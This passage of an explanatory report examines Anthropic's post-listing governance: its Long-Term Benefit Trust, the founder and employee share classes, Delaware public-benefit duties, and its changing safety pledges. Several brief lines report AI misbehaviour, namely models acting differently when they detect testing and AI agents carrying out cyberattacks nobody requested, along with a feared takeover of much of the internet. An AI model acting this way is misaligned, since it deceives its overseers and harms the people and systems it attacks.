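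Before the listing, the founders probably held a little over 15% of the votes, enough to block an attempt to end the Trust under the 85% rule if they voted together. If the rule NPR describes replaced that one, each founder can now block an attempt alone, but if all seven agree to end the Trust, they need the support of only a majority of the voting shareholders instead of nearly all of them.

### Other ways to weaken it

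The founders could try to change the charter instead. In the certificate that applied in October, loops found no provision for other shareholders to override the Trust. The certificate allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary common stock only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. The new charter Anthropic planned for the listing could have different terms.

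Delaware law would give the Trust some protection in any case. The Trust's four directors could refuse to send a charter amendment to shareholders. An amendment that harmed the Class T share's powers would generally also need a separate Class T vote, which the Trust would decide alone.

Adding seats to the board would not help the founders much. Anthropic describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the authorised members, so if the board grew from seven seats to nine, the Trust would have to get five of them.

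The bylaws, a company's internal rules for meetings and votes, are a less obvious weak point. Shareholders of a Delaware company can usually change them without the board, and a bylaw can require more than a simple majority of directors to approve a decision. If the founders used the Class F share to pass a bylaw requiring five votes out of seven, the Trust's four directors could no longer order a delay by themselves. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to prevent this in the charter or the founders' agreement, and anyone checking the Trust's security should look for a clause that does so.

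The Class T share could also disappear or pass to a new holder. According to KSL, Anthropic says it planned for such cases to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But a new holder could choose directors who interpret the charter's public-benefit provisions very differently.

Finally, some shareholders can challenge how the trustees use their power. The outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust, quoted in the forum post, wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. Enforcement can make the trustees follow the agreement, but it can't overrule a decision that complies with it. People who first bought shares in November 2026 would presumably have to wait to qualify. The company could sue sooner, but its board would normally have to approve the lawsuit, and the trustees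 elect most of the board.

### What employees vote on

Class E stock carries a vote "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic, so employees cannot use it in ordinary director elections. Popular AI describes those matters as "specified protections", which suggests that employees vote on changes to particular parts of the governance structure.

A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get a special class of stock to serve as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. The report came before the final terms, and "tie-breaker" is easy to misunderstand. Class E stock does not break a deadlock among the founders over the Class F share, because that share's votes then follow the Class A vote. Before the listing, the chief executive, not the employees, had the power to break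 ties on the board.

The word makes more sense for a conflict between the founders and the Trust. If the founders want to end the Trust and the trustees want to keep it, employees could decide which side wins. This reading also fits Mowshowitz's conclusion from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees".

Employees would be a more independent check if each had one vote than if votes were weighted by shareholding. Weighting would give far more influence to early and senior employees, who have the most money at stake in a delay and many of whom have worked with the founders for years. NPR reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so 2,651 would make a majority if each had one vote.

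Rijo reports that employees lose this voting stock if they join a competitor. The rule stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's governance, but it also penalises dissenters, because a safety researcher who left in protest for another AI company would lose the vote.

### Does the Class F share count towards the majority?

NPR and Mowshowitz are probably describing the same procedure, in which all seven founders approve the dissolution and employees help supply the majority of voting shareholders. This reading holds only if the founders' 50.1% does not count towards that majority. Otherwise, seven founders who agreed would win the shareholder vote without needing employees.

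The Class F share probably doesn't count in the shareholder vote, although NPR does not say and only the agreement can confirm this. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, so if it counted, the shareholder vote would add nothing to the founders' approval. Lawyers don't usually write a condition that is always met. Mowshowitz's reference to employees also suggests that the founders need other people's votes. However, NPR's phrase "shareholders with voting rights" would ordinarily include the Founder LLC.

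The table shows how much depends on the answer. As a rough guide, it assumes a quarter of Anthropic's outstanding shares are non-voting Class N stock, which would give the founders about 17% of the Class A votes. It includes the older 85% threshold for comparison and excludes any Class E votes.

| Shareholder approval needed | Does the Class F share count? | Support the founders need from other Class A votes |
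|---|---|---|
| Majority | Yes | None |
| Majority | No | About 40% |
| 85% | Yes | About 64% |
| 85% | No | About 82% |

Employees' Class A shares alone would probably not give the founders enough votes to overrule the Trust. The founders would need the votes of about 40% of the Class A stock they do not own. NPR estimates that employees hold $232 billion of equity, which at the offering price would be about 2.8 billion shares, or a third of that stock. Employees probably have fewer votes than this, since the estimate may include stock they cannot yet vote. The founders would therefore still need some outside investors to vote with them, unless many of those investors did not vote and the rule counted only votes cast. If founders and employees can overrule the Trust without outside help, as Mowshowitz suggests, Class E stock must add votes of its own or vote separately.

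### A dispute over a three-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in a lot of money. The Trust's four directors want to hold it back for three months of tests, and all seven founders want to release it now. The table shows the dispute from start to finish, assuming that the other three directors side with the founders and that the Class F share does not count in the vote on dissolution.

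| Stage | Who decides | Does the Class F share count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the release | Dario Amodei and his managers | No | The release goes ahead unless the board steps in |
| Ordering a delay | The board | No | The Trust's directors win, 4–3 |
| Asking shareholders to support the release | General vote | Yes | The founders win, but the delay normally stands |
| Approving dissolution | The seven founders individually | No | The attempt fails if one founder refuses |
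| Confirming dissolution | Shareholders with voting rights | Probably not | The founders win if they persuade enough employees and investors |
| Electing new directors | General vote, if it takes over the Trust's seats | Yes | The founders choose the whole board and release the model |

Winning the general vote would achieve little for the founders because, under Delaware law, the board manages the company. Shareholders can elect directors and approve certain large transactions, but they usually can't order the board to release a product. The founders would have to change who sits on the board, and the Trust controls four of the seats.

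If a board seat were empty and the new charter kept the old rule on ties, Dario Amodei could break a 3–3 split. The founders would then win initially without changing the Trust, and the trustees would have to fill the seat quickly to reverse the decision.

The founders could also have trouble getting a vote on dissolution. Under Delaware law, the board or anyone authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special shareholder meeting. The Trust's directors would be unlikely to call one to abolish the Trust. If the founders could not call one themselves, they would have to wait for the annual meeting or, if the charter allowed it, collect written approvals. A listed company must also prepare documents for its shareholders and give at least ten days' notice of a meeting, so the process would probably take weeks or months.

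By then much of the three-month delay would have passed, so the founders would gain little by dissolving the Trust over one short round of tests, and they would give up a safeguard that Anthropic has advertised since 2023. They would have a stronger reason to dissolve it if the Trust's directors blocked several models in a row or delayed one without setting an end date.

The Trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive while he was gathering support. He might still keep his place among the seven, because a dismissal over a policy dispute may not count as quitting or as "cause" for removing him from the LLC. If he did, he could continue campaigning against the Trust from outside the company.

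### When the founders want the delay

Suppose the founders want three months of tests and the Trust's directors think the model is safe enough. The directors might believe that a medical use of the model would save lives, or that the delay would hurt shareholders for little gain in safety.

The founders start with the advantage because Dario Amodei can delay the model by not releasing it. The Trust's directors could vote 4–3 to release it and replace him if he refused. A new chief executive would still need the staff who run the models, and those staff might side with the founders. The trustees could also agree with the founders and replace the directors the Trust had elected, which would end the dispute without a shareholder vote.

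If the trustees supported their directors, the founders could again try to dissolve the Trust, but this time they would have to ask shareholders to vote for a delay that reduced the company's revenue. Many outside investors would prefer the release, and employees who own shares would also bear part of the cost. The founders could therefore dissolve a cautious Trust more easily than a reckless one, unless the Class F share counts, in which case they could dissolve the Trust for either reason.

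### Could founders and employees form an alliance?

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay an advanced model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He had earlier discussed Anthropic's filing in November with Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

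Tallarita's argument depends on who would lose money from the delay. The trustees own no stock, so insisting on more tests would cost them nothing. Founders and employees own a great deal, and Tallarita expects the share price to react when a safety decision is bad for business. The people with the votes to end the Trust would therefore lose money by leaving it in place.

One reply is that unanimous agreement among the seven founders is much harder to get than the four votes needed to direct the Class F share in ordinary votes. If each founder independently had an 80% chance of supporting dissolution, all seven would support it only about 21% of the time, while at least four would support it about 97% of the time.

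But the founders would not decide independently. They have worked together for years, they would see the same test results, and two of them are siblings. If one thought the trustees were being unreasonable, the others might well think so too. In the extreme case where all seven always agreed, the chance of dissolution in this example would be 80%, not 21%. Six founders could also put heavy pressure on a seventh who held out.

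A founder who opposed dissolving the Trust might leave Anthropic in protest. If the rule requires all seven original founders to agree, that person could still block dissolution after leaving. If it requires agreement only from those who remain in the Founder LLC, resigning would remove the last obstacle to dissolution.

Employees are harder to predict than the founders. In 2023, most OpenAI employees supported their chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board. Stokel-Walker notes that the board had accused Altman only of not being "consistently candid" with it. The board gave staff no specific danger to weigh against losing him. Anthropic's trustees could make a better case by publishing test results showing that a model was unsafe, and employees who chose a company known for its caution might take those results seriously. But their loyalty to the founders and the value of their shares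 would give them reasons to oppose the trustees.

Tallarita's argument is strongest as a warning about what happens before any vote. Trustees who believe founders and employees would unite against them may accept a shorter delay or avoid the dispute. The founders could then weaken the Trust without a vote, and outsiders might never learn of it. The unanimity rule reduces this danger only if the trustees think at least one founder would side with them.

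### Who controls Anthropic after the founders leave?

Once the founder sunset ends the Class F share, the Trust will be the most powerful body in Anthropic's governance. Its four directors will be able to choose a chief executive who is not a founder. The Class T share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg reports, so this arrangement could last for decades.

Class A holders will gain the right to fill three board seats, and the founders will no longer control the shareholder vote on a merger. Large investors could therefore block a sale that the Trust's directors wanted, but they could not force one that those directors opposed.

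The staggered board will also limit shareholders. In Delaware, they can normally remove a director of such a board mid-term only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and a disagreement about strategy would not usually count as cause. Class A holders might therefore have to wait up to three years to replace a director they had elected, whereas the Trust has its own right to remove the directors it elects.

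The founders' departure will also affect how anyone could dissolve the Trust. If all seven original founders must still approve, the death of any one of them could make the Trust impossible to dissolve and the trustees almost impossible to overrule. If that requirement ends when the founders leave, a majority of the voting shareholders might be enough. Outside investors could then end the Trust for the first time, which would leave the trustees in a weaker position than they are in today. Anthropic has said it wants flexibility, which makes a Trust that can never be dissolved less likely. Investors who expect to own the stock for decades have reason to check which rule the trust agreement contains.

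## What does public benefit status require, and who can enforce it?

Public benefit status requires Anthropic's directors to weigh both safety and profit but lets them decide how much each should count. They may put safety first without breaching their duties to shareholders, and they may usually put profit first too. Members of the public cannot sue if the directors weigh the two badly, but shareholders can. Since the listing, a group of shareholders has needed only $2 million of stock between them to sue, although they would probably lose.

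### The purpose in Anthropic's charter

Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", with humanity's long-term benefit as the aim. The words "responsible" and "long-term" favour caution but set no limit on acceptable risk. "Humanity" includes both the people a new model might harm and those it might help cure.

Anthropic has changed this wording before. In its 2021 charter, the company's purpose was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who read copies obtained from the state of Delaware. Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit, as in the clause quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The new wording probably gives safety slightly more support. The change also shows that a company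 can rewrite its purpose and remain a public benefit corporation.

### The balancing duty

The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law. Ordinary corporate law applies except where these sections change it.

The most important change is section 365(a), which requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit. The law does not rank these interests or require directors to give them equal weight. For Anthropic, the people affected could include its employees, Claude's users and workers whose jobs AI changes.

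Under section 365(b), directors do not owe someone a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a Claude model could still sue Anthropic under other laws, such as negligence law, but could not sue its directors for poorly balancing the interests they must weigh.

The same section protects directors from shareholders by treating the duty as satisfied if a director's decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule. Under that rule, judges do not replace directors' business decisions with their own if the directors had no conflict of interest and took care to inform themselves.

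Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict under section 365(c), unless it would create one at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei can therefore vote on delaying a model despite his large shareholding. Shareholders would have a better argument that he had a conflict if he had a bonus that depended on the model coming out by a certain date.

### Who can sue

Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty under section 367 if they own enough stock on the day they file. At a private company they need 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company they need 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

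At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,097 shares

By comparison, 2% of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding is about 264 million shares, worth $21.9 billion. Listing therefore opened the suit to thousands of investors who could not have met the 2% requirement. The number of shares needed falls as the price rises, and was about 17,900 at the first trading price of $111.50.

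Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold. The table values them at the offering price.

| Holder | Holding | Enough to sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Small investor | 100 Class A shares, worth $8,300 | Only with others; 241 such investors would be enough |
| Co-founder | About 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion | Yes |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 5% of the company in Class N stock | Yes, if it can act independently of Anthropic |
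| Founder LLC | One Class F share | Almost certainly not |
| The Trust | One Class T share | Almost certainly not |
| Claude user without stock | None | No |

The Trust probably cannot sue. Its only share is far less than 2% of the company and has no obvious market value, because it carries no economic rights and, as Ortutay reports, the trustees cannot sell it. The trustees also cannot hold Anthropic stock directly. An investor with $2 million of stock can go to court, but trustees who think the board is neglecting the mission have to rely on their power over directors.

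Shareholders would usually bring this kind of case as a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf. To do so, they must have owned stock when the directors made the decision they are challenging, so a campaign group could not buy $2 million of shares after a dangerous release and then sue over it. Shareholders must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or explain why asking would be pointless.

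### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that worked on Anthropic's listing. Case law remains scarce, although nearly two dozen of these companies trade publicly or plan to, as the law firm Weil notes.

The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Early in 2025 MPower ran short of cash. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered new loans in return for the right to convert debt into shares. Converting all the debt would raise their stake to nearly 85%.

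Three independent directors hired their own advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders, whose combined stake could fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued the directors for not searching hard enough for better terms.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance competing interests. He did not decide whether judges should examine such sales more closely than other board decisions, which would mean asking whether the balance the directors struck was within a range of reasonableness.

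The shareholders lost because they could not overcome the protection in section 365(b). They accepted that the three directors had no conflict. They complained only about the price, when they needed to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). Their remaining option was to show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook treated this as a test for waste, which requires the company to have received essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received the cash it needed.

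This reasoning could also defeat a lawsuit about safety. Suppose shareholders complained that Anthropic's board had ignored safety test results. Their complaint would concern the public benefit and the people affected, but perhaps not shareholders' finances. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that Cook's reasoning suggests directors could win by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests. If so, a board that had studied only a revenue forecast might win the case.

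Later judges may not go that far. Morrison Foerster notes that the shareholders used the words "public benefit" only once in their complaint, so Cook did not have to rule on a serious argument about balancing. The case was also about an urgent loan, not a dangerous product. The Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view. No Delaware court is known to have found that a board broke the balancing duty.

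The ruling would help Anthropic most directly if someone tried to buy it. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) quotes Cook's statement that ordinary directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have rejected Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 just because they didn't trust him to run a public forum. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, could refuse a high bid from a buyer they thought careless about safety.

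### What a lawsuit could win

The Delaware statute does not list the remedies for a failure to balance. A judge could declare that the directors had broken their duty, block a transaction, or order the board to reconsider. An order to reconsider might change little, because the directors could study the neglected interest and reach the same decision.

A judge would be unlikely to order Anthropic to release or withdraw a particular model, because the duty concerns how directors decide and allows many outcomes. Shareholders would also need to act quickly to stop a release, and they would rarely know about the board's discussions beforehand.

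A suit is even less likely to produce damages. Most Delaware companies have a charter provision that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness. The provision cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, but under section 365(c) a failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to Anthropic, so shareholders would benefit only through the value of their stock.

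Shareholders might still find a suit worth threatening, because directors and managers may have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath if the case survives an early motion to dismiss. Shareholders may have a better chance of winning money with other kinds of lawsuit, such as one over misleading statements to investors.

### Delaying a model for safety

In their prospectus letter, quoted by Gadinis, Anthropic's founders say they held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Anthropic now has much more revenue to lose. A tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would be $1.7 billion.

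The board could lawfully accept a loss of that size. To make an informed decision, the directors should read the test results, estimate the lost revenue and consider customers who would benefit from an earlier release. A judge would be unlikely to call the delay waste, because the company would get more evidence about the model and a lower risk of causing harm in return for the lost revenue. Even a far more expensive delay would probably be lawful.

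An ordinary company could justify many such delays too. Gadinis notes that Anthropic's biggest customers include banks, insurers and drugmakers, and that it sells them trust and predictability. Anthropic's directors could reasonably argue that a serious accident would cost shareholders more than a few months' sales. Public benefit status matters most when shareholders would never recover the cost of a delay, for example if it mainly protected people who would never buy from Anthropic.

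Directors would find a delay hardest to defend if every test had gone well and nobody could identify a remaining danger. Shareholders could then ask what the directors had balanced against the lost revenue, but they would still have to persuade a judge that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that the delay was waste.

### Releasing a model to meet a revenue target

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want another month to test a model, but the company will miss its quarterly revenue target if it waits. The directors read the staff's objections and vote to release the model anyway.

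This would probably also be lawful. The directors could say that the revenue would pay for safety research, that customers needed the model, and that a delay would help less careful competitors. Anthropic has long connected its mission to commercial success. In a 2023 account of the Trust, written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, its lawyers say the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who believe this can defend almost any profitable release as good for the mission.

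Directors would have more trouble if they had never looked at the safety results. A board that discussed only the revenue target would have a weak claim to have balanced competing interests, though it might rely on the broad reading of *Drakes Landing*. A board that received incomplete results is better protected. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Directors who asked sensible questions and relied on the answers would probably count as informed even if the model later proved dangerous.

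Managers might also release the model without asking the board. Shareholders would then have no board decision to challenge and would have to argue that the directors should have made one.

So directors could lawfully choose either course on the same test results. The law affects how they should prepare for the decision more than what they decide. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. Keeping this record may lead directors to ask about safety when they otherwise would not, but a board that has already made up its mind can produce the same record.

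### The report to shareholders

Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The report must include:

- the board's objectives
- the standards it uses to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives
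- an assessment of its success

Anthropic's plan to publish a Public Benefit Report every year goes beyond this minimum. The statute does not require a company to publish its report or have an outsider check it, although a charter or bylaw can require both.

The board's power to choose both the objectives and the standards is the weak point. Anthropic could, for example, measure how many safety tests it ran instead of how many dangerous behaviours the tests missed. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. An independent standard would help, provided Anthropic did not choose an easy one.

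Morrison Foerster advises companies to treat the report as a legal obligation rather than marketing. A shareholder may not need $2 million of stock to demand an overdue report, because the threshold in section 367 applies only to suits over the balancing duty. The report could also serve as evidence in such a suit. If Anthropic set a safety objective and then reported missing it for several years, shareholders could ask what the directors had done about it.

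### Ending public benefit status

Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary company needed approval from holders of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a public benefit corporation, and a public benefit corporation needed the same approval to give up that status. Delaware repealed these requirements in 2020.

The ordinary rule for charter changes now applies, so removing the public benefit provisions requires the board's approval and then a shareholder vote, which the founders can decide with the Class F share. Other shareholders cannot end or preserve the company's public benefit status on their own, whether they dislike its mission or bought stock because of it.

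The board vote would be the harder step for the founders, because the Trust fills four of the seven seats. But Ortutay reports that the Trust directly elects only three of those directors and nominates the fourth, who cannot join the board or be removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee.

That director could decide whether Anthropic keeps its status. If they sided with the three directors from the general vote, the board would approve the amendment by four votes to three, and the Class F share could complete it. The trustees could not remove the director in time without the committee's consent. This limit on removal also weakens the Trust in any other dispute where it needs all four of its directors, including one over a model's release.

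Anthropic's charter can require more than Delaware law does to drop public benefit status, such as a larger majority or the Trust's consent. The "limited matters" on which employees vote through Class E stock could also include a change of status. Unless the charter requires its consent, the Trust might not get a separate vote, because removing the public purpose would not obviously change the rights of the Class T share. Anyone relying on Anthropic's status would need to check the charter's amendment rules.

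The founders could also keep public benefit status but change the purpose. An amendment that replaced responsible development with, say, wide access to advanced AI would need the same two approvals under the ordinary rule. It would attract less attention than giving up the status, and it could make an early release even easier to defend.

### Does the status protect the mission or the directors?

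Critics can point out that nearly every part of the statute gives directors more freedom. Directors may accept lower profits, owe nothing to the public, and are unlikely to pay damages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) makes this argument about OpenAI on behalf of investors, warning that directors' duties there do not restrain the people guarding the mission. OpenAI's directors must ignore investors on safety and security matters, whereas Anthropic describes a duty to balance all three interests, with no such exception.

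People worried about safety can make the opposite complaint, that the duty does not restrain directors who favour profit. Both complaints are fair, because a judge who defers to the board will usually do so whether it is cautious or reckless.

Supporters reply that the status gives a company's promises a legal basis that a slogan lacks. Ortutay notes that Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the words did not bind the company. Anthropic's charter states its purpose, directors must consider that purpose, and shareholders can sue if they do not. Morrison Foerster also denies that the status is a "get out of jail free" card for managers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* accepts that courts generally defer to boards, but argues that Anthropic's mission still shapes its commercial decisions, including whether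 to take defence contracts.

The critics are right about enforcement. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is taking too many risks has a right to sue, but little chance of changing a decision the board has made carefully. Public benefit status is much more useful to directors who already want to be cautious. Without it, the Trust's directors would owe the same duties as those of an ordinary company. If they delayed a model to protect the public, they would have to show that the delay also served shareholders in the long run.

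## What has Anthropic promised about safety and business pressure, and what holds it to that?

The law leaves Anthropic's directors free to put safety or profit first, so outsiders must judge the company largely by its promises and its record. Dario Amodei made the boldest promise at the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to NPR, he said Anthropic would take as long as it needed, in both training and releasing its systems, to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added.

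The promise has no time limit, and it covers training as well as release. But Amodei did not name a test that a model must pass, so Anthropic's managers decide when they are confident enough. Nobody can sue merely because the company breaks the promise, although investors may have a claim if a statement misled them.

Amodei also said that the listing strengthened Anthropic's resolve by improving its finances. This is plausible in the short run. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion in October, and the offering and private placement added more than $100 billion. Anthropic could afford to go several months without a new model, but not indefinitely, because it has promised to spend far more than this on computing power.

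### Who can change or enforce each promise

| Promise | Where it appears | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Charter | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders with enough stock, through the balancing duty |
| Describe the company and its risks truthfully | Prospectus | Nobody, for investors who have already relied on it | Those investors and the SEC |
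| Follow published safety procedures | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Regulators, where a law requires the procedure |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Amodei's September essay | Anthropic | Nobody, unless the evaluators have a contract |
| Take as long as safety requires | Amodei's Nasdaq speech | Anthropic | Nobody |
| Use about 5% of the company for public benefit | Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, which owns the fund | Probably nobody |
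| Give away 80% of the founders' equity | Personal pledges | Each founder | A charity, if a founder has signed an agreement with it |

The charter has the most legal force, but its wording is too vague to settle whether Anthropic should release a particular model. Amodei's promise addresses that question more directly, but Anthropic could drop it at any time without breaking any law.

### Safety warnings in the prospectus

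Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its decisions "may not prioritize short-term financial results". This resembles the vow, but it doesn't oblige the company to be cautious. Companies list risks so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. If Anthropic delays a model and its shares fall, its lawyers can point to this sentence.

They could point to other sentences if a model caused a disaster. NPR quotes a warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers are careless. Anthropic also tells investors that its safeguards may be inadequate, that it may fail to identify which abilities need restricting, and that people may get around its restrictions.

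Mowshowitz, who read the October version closely, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety. He took the document to mean that the company would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. It would let in outside evaluators, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

He also describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. By his account, the company says it will lose to its rivals without this. That is hard to reconcile with the vow, because managers who believe they could lose the whole business by being cautious will be under pressure to feel confident early, even if no shareholder complains.

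The dry tone of the prospectus is weaker evidence, since lawyers write these documents defensively. Amodei was more direct in person. At an event held by JPMorgan Chase, a lead underwriter, he told the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, "We're very paranoid" about AI safety (AFP, *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, 2026). Investors who bought at the offering had reason to expect some caution that would cost the company money.

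### The promise to pause

Anthropic once made a much more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, dated September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which are levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

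Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, nine months before the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced the change in a post introducing version 3.0 of the policy, which it called a "voluntary framework". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

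Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy avoided binding the company in advance.

The argument has some merit, because a pause by Anthropic alone would not stop OpenAI or Google and might leave Anthropic with less influence over how they behave. But the old commitment mattered most when a pause would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, and competition is the main business pressure on an AI company. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the policy to protect the world or its market position, because either motive would have led to the same change.

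Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's voluntary safety promises were worth anything.

A weaker form of the pause may survive. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous article, describes a pause that applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide that two conditions are both met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, so the company's conduct probably still depends partly on what its rivals do.

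The rest of version 3.4 relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals, and Risk Reports, which are subject to outside review. In February, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method that was at least as good at defeating its protections against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards.

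That goal was specific enough that Anthropic could fail to meet it, and the company keeps its old goals online, so readers can see when it changes one. Anthropic still chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them. The old policy specified what Anthropic should do if safety work fell behind, but missing a roadmap goal does not by itself stop a model.

The law adds a small constraint. GovAI notes that policies of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they may rewrite it if they publish the new version and explain the change.

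### The pacing essays

In September 2026, Amodei returned to the idea of slowing down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

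He proposed three steps:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The other steps need competitors or governments to act, which supports Mowshowitz's reading. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

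The evaluators could make Anthropic's other promises more credible, because part of their job is to check whether the company keeps them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike banks, which cannot send their supervisors away, Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily. They would be a stronger check if they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

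In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written in November, Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work. He called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a managed pace of development. He still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, which required Anthropic to pause if its own precautions fell behind.

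Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit on everyone's progress could protect Anthropic's lead, which is a good reason not to let the company write the rules. It is a weaker reason to oppose having rules, since a law would also bind Anthropic, including its work on recursive self-improvement, which Mowshowitz considers central to its business.

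### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, describes a fund that could make large donations to non-profits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose jobs to AI. The fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the offering price. This is 6.4% of the shares outstanding after the offering, so the company's figure of 5% probably also counts stock it has promised but not yet issued.

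The board may, but does not have to, add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the value reached $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake could grow from 5% to 7%, or from $50 billion to $105 billion. These additions would dilute other shareholders.

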